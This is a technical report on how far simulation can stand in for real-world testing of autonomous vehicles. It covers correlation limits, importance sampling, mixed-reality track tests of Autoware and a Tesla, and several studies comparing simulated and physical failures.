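Let f be the share of cases that fail in reality, g the share that fail in simulation, and b the share that fail in both. The correlation is

ρ = (b − fg) / √[f(1 − f) g(1 − g)]

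When failures are rare, this simplifies to

ρ² ≈ (b / f) · (b / g)

How much real testing simulation can replace depends mainly on the share of real-test failures that also occur in simulation and the share of simulated failures that also occur in real tests. The many cases that pass in both settings have little effect.

Suppose the real and simulated cars each fail in one in 1,000 cases, and half of the real car's failures also occur in simulation. The two results agree in 99.9% of cases, but their correlation is only 0.5, so simulation can replace at most a quarter of the real runs. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 20% of its value would take about 25,000 random real runs without simulation and about 19,000 with it.

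The rough estimates for GoMentum are even worse. In them, 16 of the 26 simulated failures are real, and simulation misses about 85 other real failures. This implies a correlation of about 0.3 between simulated and real results, so simulation could replace no more than 9% of the real runs.

A small set of paired runs may not reveal the problem. If the crash rate is one in 1,000, 138 real runs have an 87% chance of including no crash. Without a crash, the estimated correlation would be undefined, and the basic calculation would return a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty.

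Badithela and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their robot easier starting positions. Its average score rose to 0.98 out of 1, leaving few failures for the simulator to predict, and the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to −0.05. The differences between the two had twice the variance of the real scores, so adding simulations didn't help. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (2025), a paper on structural engineering methods, also warns that control variates can become less effective when failures are rare.

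A team can keep more information by measuring how close each run came to a crash than by recording only whether it failed. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe conditional value-at-risk, the average severity of the worst results, such as the worst 5%. Unlike a failure rate, it distinguishes a slight breach of a safety margin from a serious one. But only one real run in 20 falls in the worst 5%, so a precise estimate still takes a lot of driving.

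### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deals with rarity by changing which cases the team runs. The crash rate is again the sum of p(x) · P(A|x), the frequency of each case times its chance of a crash. If q(x) is the share of tests the team gives to case x, multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P(A) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · P(A|x)

This sum is an average over cases drawn from q. The team can therefore draw its tests from q, weight each result by w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and average the weighted results. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every case in which the car could crash.

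For example, suppose pedestrians hesitate in 1% of crossings, and the car hits them in 10% of those but never in any other crossing. The true crash rate is then one per 1,000 crossings.

| Crossing | Share of real traffic | Share of tests | Weight | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian hesitates | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Any other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

In 1,000 tests, the team would see about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.02, so the weighted total is one, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct rate. Random sampling would produce one crash on average and often none.

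The variance for a single test is

Σ p(x) · w(x) · P(A|x) − P(A)²

or 0.000019 here, compared with 0.000999 for random sampling. The team needs about 53 times fewer tests. A standard error of 20% takes 475 runs instead of 25,000, or 79 to 119 hours at the GoMentum pace.

Liu and colleagues apply this to whole stretches of simulated traffic. For each time step, they divide the natural probability of the other road users' actions by their probability in the test, then multiply these ratios together to get the weight of the drive. If a dangerous cut-in has a natural probability of one in 10,000 and the test raises it to one in ten, that step contributes a factor of 0.001. Changing many actions would make the weights vary enormously, so at each critical moment the researchers change only the actions of the vehicle that poses the greatest danger. They favour actions that are reasonably common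 and likely to cause a crash.

### A poor guess about danger

The 53-fold saving depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the car also fails to detect pedestrians when the sun is low. Low-sun crossings make up another 1% of traffic, and the car crashes in 10% of them, so the true crash rate is two per 1,000. The engineers expect no trouble there, so they give these crossings only one test in 10,000. Each such test has a weight of 100.

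The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is 50 times that of random sampling. In about 99 out of 100 campaigns of 1,000 tests, no low-sun crash occurs and the estimate is about one per 1,000, half the true rate. The calculated 95% interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.3 per 1,000 and exclude the true rate. In the remaining campaign, a single low-sun crash raises the estimate to about 101 per 1,000. Leaving out the low-sun crossings altogether would make the estimate too low on average, no matter how many tests were run.

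Engineers can limit the variance by drawing some of the tests from ordinary traffic. If they draw half the tests this way, no test's weight can exceed two, and the variance can't be much more than twice that of random sampling.

This precaution seems worthwhile. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their method uses a model of a human driver, in place of the car under test, to estimate how dangerous each action is. That is reasonable for aggressive cut-ins, but it could miss faults that human drivers don't have.

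### Unbiased for which world?

If all the tests are simulated, importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in simulation. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used *TeraSim*, a traffic simulator from the same University of Michigan group, to estimate that the open-source driving system Autoware crashed 0.00416 times per mile, based on about 6,000 simulated drives. That is about one crash every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the reported crash rate used in the RAND mileage calculation.

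Autoware may have driven very badly, or the simulated traffic may have been too hostile. Another 6,000 drives would narrow the error bars but would not help decide between these explanations. Liu and colleagues adjust their simulated traffic until its crashes resemble those in human driving data, which should make the simulated road users more realistic. The group has also put a real car on a track among simulated road users. But matching crashes between simulated human drivers does not show that Autoware brakes the same way in simulation as in a real car.

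Control variates correct for an unrealistic simulator because their formula includes real test results. Importance sampling can do the same if the team uses simulation only to choose the sampling distribution q, then physically runs the cases drawn from it. Mahboob and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement in robotics.

In the GoMentum tests, six of the 23 track runs (26%) were unsafe, but eight of the runs came from the 2% of cases that had failed in simulation. To correct for this, each of those eight runs gets a weight of about 0.06 and each of the other 15 gets 1.5. The weighted failure rate is 7.8%, of which 6.5 percentage points come from one unsafe run among the 15. Even 7.8% isn't a valid estimate for the scenario, because the cases were not a random sample.

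When a tester can do fewer than 100 runs, Li and colleagues consider importance sampling too demanding in most cases, so they use small fixed test sets instead.

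## What does a real car in virtual traffic add?

A crash rate from pure simulation depends on how accurately the simulator models tyres, brakes and other road users. When a real car responds to virtual traffic on an empty track, only the other road users are simulated. Nobody gets hurt if the car hits a virtual pedestrian. The crew also doesn't have to trigger a dummy by hand, and manual triggering was the main source of timing errors at GoMentum.

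### How the loop works

The car and the simulator exchange information many times a second:

1. Equipment on the car or beside the track measures the car's position, speed and heading.
2. The simulator moves a copy of the car to the same place in a digital twin of the track.
3. The virtual road users respond to the copy. A virtual pedestrian might step out when it comes within 20 metres, for example.
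4. The simulator sends information about the virtual road users to the real car's driving software.
5. The software steers or brakes the real car, and the cycle starts again.

Outdoors, the car's position usually comes from real-time kinematic GPS, which uses corrections from a base station to locate it to within a few centimetres. The simulated traffic lights also have to match the physical ones. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, the simulator and the physical signals share the same state.

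Every step takes time, and the car keeps moving. If the information is δ seconds old and the car is closing on a virtual vehicle at speed v, the gap between them is wrong by about

v × δ

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported an average communication delay of 33 milliseconds. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, this delay causes an error of about one metre. That makes little difference to most motorway tests, but it could reverse the result in a marginal case.

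### Object lists and altered images

The simplest method is to send the planner a list of virtual objects with their positions and speeds. This tests planning, control and the physical car, but not the sensors or the perception software.

Engineers can also generate complete camera or lidar data for the car's current position and feed it to the perception software. The software then has to detect the virtual pedestrian itself, but the scene it processes is artificial.

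The most realistic method adds virtual objects to the data from the car's own sensors. Each pixel of the camera image becomes a mixture:

I = αV + (1 − α)R

where R is the real pixel, V is the virtual one, and α is the opacity of the virtual object. Inside a virtual pedestrian α is one, away from the pedestrian it is zero, and along the outline it can be anything in between.

In lidar and depth-camera data, a nearer surface hides a farther one, so the combined reading is

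d = min(d_real, d_virtual)

If a virtual pedestrian walks behind a real parked van, the van is nearer, so its reading stays in the data. The camera image needs the same comparison of distances, or the pedestrian will appear in front of the van. Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023) compared depths this way in *Sim-on-Wheels*. They also matched the sunlight to the weather, place and time of day, and gave virtual objects shadows.

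| Test | Sensor data | Perception software | Planning and control software | Brakes, tyres and steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real or bypassed | Real | Simulated |
| Real car, object list | Bypassed | Bypassed | Real | Real |
| Real car, simulated sensor data | Simulated | Real | Real | Real |
| Real car, virtual objects added to sensor data | Real except for the virtual objects | Real | Real | Real |
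| Track replay with a dummy | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The exception in the fourth row is important because the virtual pedestrian is what the car has to detect. Engineers usually call a test vehicle-in-the-loop if everything around the car is simulated, and mixed-reality if they insert virtual road users into a real scene.

### From 25 million tests to 156

Much of the work with full-size cars comes from one University of Michigan group, which began with simulation. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built virtual motorway traffic from recordings of human drivers. They made the traffic more dangerous by changing fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car, and used importance sampling to correct the crash rate for these changes.

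One simulated car needed about 87,000 tests of 400 metres each instead of 44 million, a 500-fold reduction. For a second car, the reduction was about 6,000-fold. With the best setting, the computing time for the first car fell from 19 hours to just over three minutes on 500 processor cores. The tests used no physical car, and the researchers acknowledged that the method did not test perception.

In 2023, the group trained a neural network to decide when a virtual vehicle should do something dangerous. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a network has almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers discarded the moments when nothing critical happened. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. On a simulated two-lane motorway, using the trained traffic reduced the number of tests from 190 million to 91,000.

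They then put a real Lincoln MKZ, running Autoware, into virtual traffic at two Michigan test tracks, a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility and the urban streets and roundabouts of Mcity. Roadside radios sent the car the positions of virtual vehicles in a message format designed for communication between real ones. The researchers also drew the virtual vehicles into the camera images, but Autoware's planner used the radio messages, so the experiment tested the planning software and the car's physical response but not perception.

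The estimated crash rate reached a precision of plus or minus 30% after about 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimate that ordinary traffic would require 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, which makes their method more than 100,000 times faster.

Nobody drove those 25 million tests, of course. With random sampling and 90% confidence, the number needed is

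n = 1.645² (1 − p) / (0.3² p) ≈ 30 / p

where p is the chance of a crash in one test. This formula reproduces the figure for the simulated motorway, where 1.58 crashes per ten million tests gives 190 million tests. Working backwards from the track figures, the Lincoln's estimated crash rate must have been about 1.2 per million tests on the motorway loop and 1.4 per million at Mcity.

Those rates are surprisingly low for research software, and the virtual traffic may be part of the reason. With the group's realistic traffic models, the track experiment would have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the researchers used simpler models of human driving on the track. In simulation with the realistic models, the saving for 4-kilometre drives was about 2,000-fold, which is still very large but a small fraction of the saving claimed for the track.

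Michigan Engineering (2023) described the method as "making testing much cheaper", but the paper counts tests and doesn't compare money or staff hours. It also compares the track results with the number of tests that ordinary traffic would need, rather than with a simulation of the same Lincoln, so it doesn't show how using a real car changed the outcome. Mcity announced that outside researchers would soon be able to run similar mixed-reality tests remotely.

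### Autoware's results at Mcity

In the group's latest study, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a newer version called Autoware.Universe. They first checked 14 driving competencies in simulation, such as following another car or entering a roundabout. They chose these competencies to cover the main types of collision in the local crash records. They ran each of the 783 test cases three times, and a single collision was enough to fail a competency.

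Autoware passed six. It coped with a car cutting in, a car ahead in its lane, a car drifting into its lane from the same direction, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

| Competency | Test cases | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
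| Another vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

Two scenarios can both count as failures despite very different collision rates. Autoware collided in seven of 273 runs when turning left across traffic and in 78 of 99 when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and it failed both scenarios. A pass also does not mean that the car drove well. At the crosswalk, it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone, and it overreacted to most of the cars that cut in.

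The researchers bypassed perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the faults behind these collisions must lie in prediction, planning or control.

To estimate a crash rate, Liu and colleagues then simulated about 3,500 laps of Mcity in occasionally aggressive traffic, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. After correcting for the extra danger, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The group's earlier estimate with TeraSim was 4.16 per thousand miles.

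The simulated traffic seems realistic, at least in its crash rate. When only simulated human drivers were on the road, they crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records.

The new estimate is much higher than the 2023 track experiment implied. Even if each of the 117 Mcity tests had covered only a tenth of a mile, 1.4 crashes per million tests would be 14 per million miles, about 1/200 of the new figure of 3,010. Both the Autoware version and the virtual traffic had changed, and nobody can say how much each change contributed without running both Autoware versions in the same traffic.

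The laps were useful for finding faults. In one roundabout, Autoware replanned its path to avoid an encroaching car and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction software, which didn't account for traffic lights, predicted that another car would drive through a red light.

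### What happened on the track

The physical part of the study was much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced two situations: a vehicle turning left across its path and a child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Self-propelled platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child, and adjusted their movements to the Tesla's measured position and speed. These tests used no virtual traffic. The Tesla relied only on its own sensors and received no information from the test equipment.

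The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each of the two competencies. Ten passes are too few to show that failures are rare. In simulation, Autoware collided in 56% and 79% of runs for the same competencies, but the Tesla ran different software, so comparing these results cannot be used to judge the simulator.

The mixed-reality test used Autoware in a Lincoln MKZ. Virtual vehicles surrounded the real car on the same route as in the simulation, and the researchers again sent object positions straight to the planner. In the example they describe, the Lincoln had a green light at a junction when a virtual car coming from its right ran the red light. The Lincoln braked but still hit the virtual car.

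Liu and colleagues call the crashes on the track "consistent with the simulation testing results", but they don't give the number of laps or crashes, or any measure of agreement. They describe the physical tests as a check, made with limited resources, that the framework works on a real track, and the tests don't support a stronger conclusion. They could have measured agreement by driving a set of laps on the track and in simulation, with the virtual traffic following the same rules, and comparing crashes per lap and types of crash.

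The software was also at least seven months old when the paper was published in 2026, because Liu and colleagues had already reported the crash rate and the Tesla tests in a May 2025 preprint. Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies according to the preprint's abstract and the 2026 table, but eight according to the preprint's introduction.

### The same obstacles in four kinds of test

An experiment with a model car suggests how much a test can miss when it bypasses perception. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests on the same obstacle courses. Infrared cameras around an indoor track measured the car's position 100 times a second.

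The researchers used two driving systems, an end-to-end one that relied on a camera and a modular one that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. The easy course had two obstacles on straight sections, where the car had plenty of time to react. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with an unfamiliar background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

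| Driving system and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
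| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced false alarms for the end-to-end system on the hard course, and it missed real failures by that system in the new room and by the modular system on the hard course. The number of failures in mixed reality matched the real-world number in every row.

The end-to-end results on the hard course show why Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that the perception gap mattered more than the actuation gap (the difference between simulated and real vehicle motion). Given the same throttle commands as the real car, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors because a real car carried out the commands. But the end-to-end system still failed all five runs because its images were simulated. The researchers had trained it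 on real images, and it stopped failing once it received real images with only the obstacles drawn in.

The distances between paths show the same pattern. The researchers measured them with the Fréchet distance, which works like the Skorokhod distance but ignores timing. For the end-to-end system on the hard course, the simulated path was 3.25 metres from the real one, the vehicle-in-the-loop path 3.55 metres and the mixed-reality path 0.30 metres.

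For the modular system, they could test the explanation directly by bypassing perception on the hard course and giving the planner the exact obstacle positions. The real car, which had failed four of eight runs, then passed all eight. A test that sends an object list to the planner, as both Michigan track experiments did, would have missed all four failures.

The samples are small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality on the hard course, all four failures in the 16 runs would still occur in the real runs one time in 26. The mixed-reality result, four failures in eight runs, is compatible with any true failure rate between 16% and 84%. The runs also repeated only three layouts, using a model car and a simple simulator. The researchers expect full-size cars and better simulators to have similar problems, but to a different degree.

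Their image quality measurements also need careful interpretation. On a scale where identical images score one, the simulated obstacle scenes scored 0.21 against real images and the mixed-reality scenes 0.93. But most of a mixed-reality image is the real image, so it was bound to score well. The inserted objects were less accurate. The boxes drawn around the real and virtual versions shared 90% of their combined area with a single obstacle at 1.2 metres, but only 29% with two obstacles 1.6 metres away.

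Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests to replay failures first found in simulation. In a hybrid campaign, these tests would come between screening and the track replay. If a simulated failure disappears once the car's brakes are real, the crew doesn't need to restage it on the track with a dummy. If it persists, it could still be caused by a flaw in the virtual pedestrian's behaviour or appearance, so it would remain a candidate for a full track replay.

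### Virtual pedestrians for a full-size vehicle

Shen and colleagues built a system of this kind for a two-seat electric vehicle at the University of Illinois. An onboard computer drew virtual people and objects into the camera images while the vehicle drove on a closed track. The team ran 40 variations of four situations: a stationary obstacle, a vehicle running a red light, a jaywalker, and a jaywalker who steps out from behind something.

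The hidden jaywalker was the hardest for the modular driving system, which collided in 96% of runs, compared with 58% for an end-to-end system. With a visible jaywalker, the modular system collided in 12.5% of runs and the end-to-end system in 87.5%. A human driver who watched the altered video on a screen collided in 8% of the hidden-jaywalker runs. A real pedestrian would be at risk in these tests, and a dummy would often need replacing.

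To measure realism, the researchers compared virtual objects with real ones in the same positions. A perception model's outlines of the real and virtual obstacles overlapped by 84%. The modular system avoided a collision with both kinds of obstacle, but the vehicle's final position differed by 1.09 metres on average, which is about half a second of driving at the target speed of two metres per second. They compared only stationary obstacles, so the results don't show whether the vehicle would respond to a real jaywalker as it did to a virtual one.

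Drawing the objects also slowed the vehicle's reactions. With the modular system, drawing took 98 of the 455 milliseconds between the camera image and the driving command. Shen and colleagues report an increase of 18 to 21% across the two systems, but those figures are shares of the total delay. Relative to the delay without drawing, the increase is 23 to 28%. At two metres per second, the vehicle travels an extra 20 centimetres before it responds, and at 15 metres per second it would travel an extra 1.5 metres.

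This kind of delay can cause false alarms that neither a pure simulation nor a test with a dummy would produce. The end-to-end system often braked late for jaywalkers, although it had rarely done so on recorded data, and the researchers suspect that a difference in delay caused the late braking. Part of that delay came from the test equipment, so some collisions might not have happened with a real person in the road.

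## How often do simulated results hold on a real vehicle?

Researchers often compare simulated driving with real driving, but they seldom report whether the two give the same pass-fail verdict. In their October 2026 review of 235 studies on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 132 that compared simulation with matching real data or runs. Only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions, and only eight gave a pass-fail rate or counted how often a human had to take over.

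The reviewers also looked for studies that covered more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They found 61 studies that covered at least two, nine that covered at least three, and three that covered all four. Even those three may not show how an error of one kind leads to an error of another.

An error in a simulated camera image affects the verdict only if it changes the car's driving enough to cross the pass-fail limit. Suppose a simulator draws a pedestrian with too much contrast, so the simulated car detects her 0.3 seconds sooner than the real one would. At ten metres per second, the real car then stops three metres closer to her. Both cars pass if the simulated car stopped eight metres away, but if it stopped two metres away, the real car would hit her and the simulation has missed a failure. Because the same image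 error can matter in one test case and not in another, a score for image realism can't replace a comparison of simulated and real verdicts.

A simulated trajectory can also match a track run even when the system under test behaves differently. *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, by Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, compared Daimler Truck's simulator with eight track runs of a truck's driver-assistance systems. In five runs, the truck approached a stationary car at motorway speed. Every verdict matched the simulation, although the truck's speed or heading was outside the researchers' tolerance in two runs. In the other three, the truck turned right across a pedestrian's path, and all the trajectories matched. But in one, the automatic brake, which had worked in simulation, did not intervene, and the trajectory matched because the driver braked instead.

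### 1,152 simulated J-turns and two real ones

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) used simulation to decide where a real car could attempt a J-turn, a dangerous manoeuvre in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller, G-Maneuver, gives a fixed command in each of five phases and switches between phases at set speeds and headings. Its developers had reported a success rate of 90.11%, but only on dry asphalt from a single starting condition.

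For the new tests, the car had to turn 170 to 190 degrees while the controller was active. It also had to be settled during the last half-second, with a yaw rate (how fast it rotates, seen from above) of at most 20 degrees per second and a sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it is going) of at most 15 degrees.

The researchers varied six things in the CARLA simulator: the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre, the reverse speed at which steering begins, the heading at which counter-steering begins, the lighting, and how long the simulation continued afterwards. This gave 1,152 combinations. The car completed the turn in 215 of them (18.7%), and in 195 of those (16.9% of all combinations) it was also settled at the end. It turned too little in 58% of the trials and too far in 24%.

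The 16.9% acceptance rate is not a success rate for real driving. Two of the six parameters are controller settings, and half of their combinations never worked. The car also failed all 288 trials that began half a second after the simulator placed it on the road, probably because it was still bouncing on its suspension. A real car already standing on the road doesn't have this problem. Without those 288 trials, the acceptance rate is 22.6%.

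The result also depended on the scoring rule. The simulator's built-in rule allowed more error and kept measuring after the controller had finished, and it gave a different result from the new rule on 191 of the same 1,152 trials. The combination of speed and heading that scored highest under the built-in rule, with 54.2% successes, had none under the new rule, because the car stopped short and then coasted round to the required heading. Simulation and track results can differ for the same reason if they are scored under different rules.

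To avoid running every combination, the researchers designed a search for the boundary between success and failure:

1. Test every combination of the lowest and highest parameter values in each type of weather (128 trials).
2. Where two tested points on a line disagree, test the point halfway between them, and repeat until the boundary lies between neighbouring values (60 trials).
3. Test points in the middle of the ranges, in case the extremes have missed something (32 trials).
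4. Test all the neighbours of every successful point (411 trials).

The search was checked by looking up the logged results. Its 631 trials included 181 of the 195 successes, whereas 631 random trials would have included about 107. It missed the other 14 in two small regions at higher speeds. For choosing where to send a real car, overlooking a safe region is much less harmful than calling an unsafe one safe.

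The real tests consisted of two J-turns by a Mini Cooper S in an open car park, with a robot turning the steering wheel. The car reversed at about six metres per second, a speed at which the simulation suggested it could complete the turn without approaching a dynamic limit. This region is called the "safe zone", but with steering set to begin at that speed, the simulated car succeeded in only 43.8% of trials at the earliest counter-steering setting and in none at the two later ones.

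| Measurement | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of accepted simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heading change | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

Both real turns were within the ten-degree tolerance, and the car stayed under control. With only two successes, we can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate in those conditions is above 22%. The researchers didn't test the real car in conditions where the simulated car had failed, so they couldn't tell whether any of the simulated failures were false alarms.

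Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that heading change, sideslip and yaw rate adjusted for speed transfer to the real car, while forces and roll do not. The evidence about forces is strong, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration was 17 metres per second squared, about 1.7 times gravity, while tyres with the simulator's highest friction coefficient, 0.9, can supply only about 0.9 times gravity. In a separate set of 98 simulations, sideways acceleration peaked at about 4.9 times gravity. The simulated car also leaned about a tenth as much as the real one, although harder cornering should make a car lean more. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

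The evidence for the measurements that did transfer is weaker. The real car had no sideslip sensor, so the researchers calculated sideslip from its heading, assuming that it kept moving in a straight line. With this method, any car that spins through 180 degrees has a peak sideslip close to 90 degrees, so the agreement between 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation was almost guaranteed.

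The yaw rates need adjusting for speed before they can be compared, because the real car reached only 5.6 metres per second and the simulated car reached 12.8 in the 98 simulations. The simulated yaw rate peaked at 208 degrees per second. Dividing peak yaw rate by peak speed gives about 7 degrees per metre for the first real run, 23 for the second and 16 for the simulations. The simulated value lies between the two real ones, but those differ by a factor of three. The real and simulated curves look closer than this in the published plot because the researchers compressed the real turn to 1.5 seconds and rescaled its yaw rate.

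### Missed failures on a small robot

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) also ran physical tests of cases that had passed in simulation, so they could count failures the simulation had missed. They used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot whose neural network steers it around a taped track using camera images. They tried to make the robot fail by adding up to ten circular patches of noise to the images.

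Researchers chose 60 of 600 noise patterns, 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that had not. They ran each pattern twice in simulation and once on the real robot, then compared each simulated run with the physical one.

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Simulated robot left the track** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulated robot stayed on the track** | 28 | 31 |

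Of the 61 simulated failures, 95% also occurred on the robot. But simulation predicted only 58 of the 86 physical failures (67%). The other 28 passed in simulation, so 47% of simulated passes failed on the robot. Because the 120 comparisons come from only 60 physical runs, that figure is equivalent to roughly 14 failures in 30 tests, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 66%.

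The real robot failed with 43 of the 60 patterns, so picking patterns from that set at random would have produced failures 72% of the time. Screening in simulation raised this to 95%, an improvement by a factor of only 1.3. The share of physical failures that simulation caught, 67%, also depends on how the patterns were selected. About 70% of the original patterns had made the simulated robot fail. If the tested set had matched that proportion, simulation would have caught about 82% of the physical failures at the same error rates.

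Some of the missed failures may have little to do with the simulator's accuracy. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the noise patterns worked on more than one layout, but this also made the real course harder. Failure was also defined differently in the two settings. The simulated robot failed when it strayed too far from the centre line, while the real one failed when both front wheels had crossed the tape and the camera could no longer see the tape.

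The result shows that a simulator can miss a third of real failures even when nearly all the failures it reports are real. The experiment can't establish how many failures a car simulator misses, because it used a small robot on a taped track with no other road users, and didn't test emergency braking or tyre grip at speed. The robot also steered by camera alone, whereas many automated cars can check a camera against radar or lidar. The noise patches are unlike anything normally found on a road.

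### Earlier comparisons

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) found a similar pattern with a model car. The experiment ran three lane-keeping networks on a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car and in a simulated copy of its 11-metre track. It altered the camera images with 19 effects, including blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The real car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 combinations that the simulated car passed. The published totals suggest that about nine in ten simulated failures recurred on the real car.

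The result was the opposite for adversarial images, which contain a pattern designed to mislead a particular network. Of those 36 combinations, 16 were worse in simulation and none was worse on the real car. The simulator therefore understated the effect of one kind of fault and overstated the effect of another, so no single safety margin would correct both.

Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and real cars, so some disagreements may come from differences in training. They also drove only one lap per combination, so the reality gap cannot be separated from ordinary variation between laps. Under normal conditions, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the real car followed a rougher path.

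The researchers also looked for a way to predict which simulated passes would fail in reality. Physically testing only the 42 passes in which the network had been least certain about its steering, instead of all 86, would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. A random 42 would have caught about 12. The paper overstates the time saved, giving 12.8 hours when skipping 44 five-minute tests saves 3.7. The researchers appear to have multiplied five minutes by the percentage of tests saved instead of the number.

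*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) compared Volvo's simulator with 14 runs of a full-size car on a Swedish test track. In each run, the car approached a stationary target, responded to another vehicle cutting in, or followed a vehicle that moved aside to reveal a stationary one. Simulated and real speeds correlated at 0.99 in every run. For acceleration along the road, the correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, with typical errors of 15 to 37%.

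Fei and colleagues did not compare pass or fail verdicts, and these correlations are weak evidence that the verdicts would agree. If the simulated car were always two metres further from the target than the real one, the distances would correlate perfectly, but a real collision could appear as a pass in simulation. The team also adjusted the simulation after the track runs, setting the car's speed, the other vehicle's path and the sensor's range to match them. That is a sensible way to check the planning software and the vehicle model, but screening is harder because engineers have to simulate the case before they know how the track run will go.

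Simulated failures do not recur at a standard rate. In these experiments, the rate was 95% for the robot, five of eight track runs at GoMentum, and at most one of seven cases in the lane-keeping tests on German roads. It depends on the simulator, the driving system, and how many of the chosen cases would have failed anyway.

### Sensors and vehicle dynamics

When verdicts disagree, engineers can look for the cause by replacing one part of the test and keeping the rest the same.

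Simulated sensors are often unrealistically accurate. Volvo's simulator reported the position of every visible object within range, so the simulated car could never mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Engineers can check whether perception caused a failure on the track by repeating the run and giving the car exact object positions, as in the comparison of four test modes.

Reisgys and colleagues ran the reverse test by adding a realistic sensor error to the simulation's measured distance to the stationary car. In that test case, the simulated truck braked earlier and its trajectory no longer matched any of the five track runs, but every verdict stayed the same.

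Errors in vehicle dynamics are easier to isolate because engineers can test for them without the driving software. They can send the same recorded steering, throttle and brake commands to the real and simulated cars and compare how they move. For the J-turn simulator, a useful first test would be to drive both cars in a circle at gradually increasing speed and measure roll and sideways acceleration. If the simulated car leans too little at every speed, the suspension model is wrong. The test should extend to the speeds and forces of the planned manoeuvre.

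### Delays and other road users

A real car takes time to process an image, send a command and move its steering or brakes. Stocco and colleagues' simulator did not include the delay between the network's decision and the mechanical response, and they name this as one likely reason the real car's path was rougher. Engineers can measure the delay by sending a sudden command and timing the response, then add the same delay to the simulation. If the simulated result then changes to match the track result, the delay is enough to explain the original difference.

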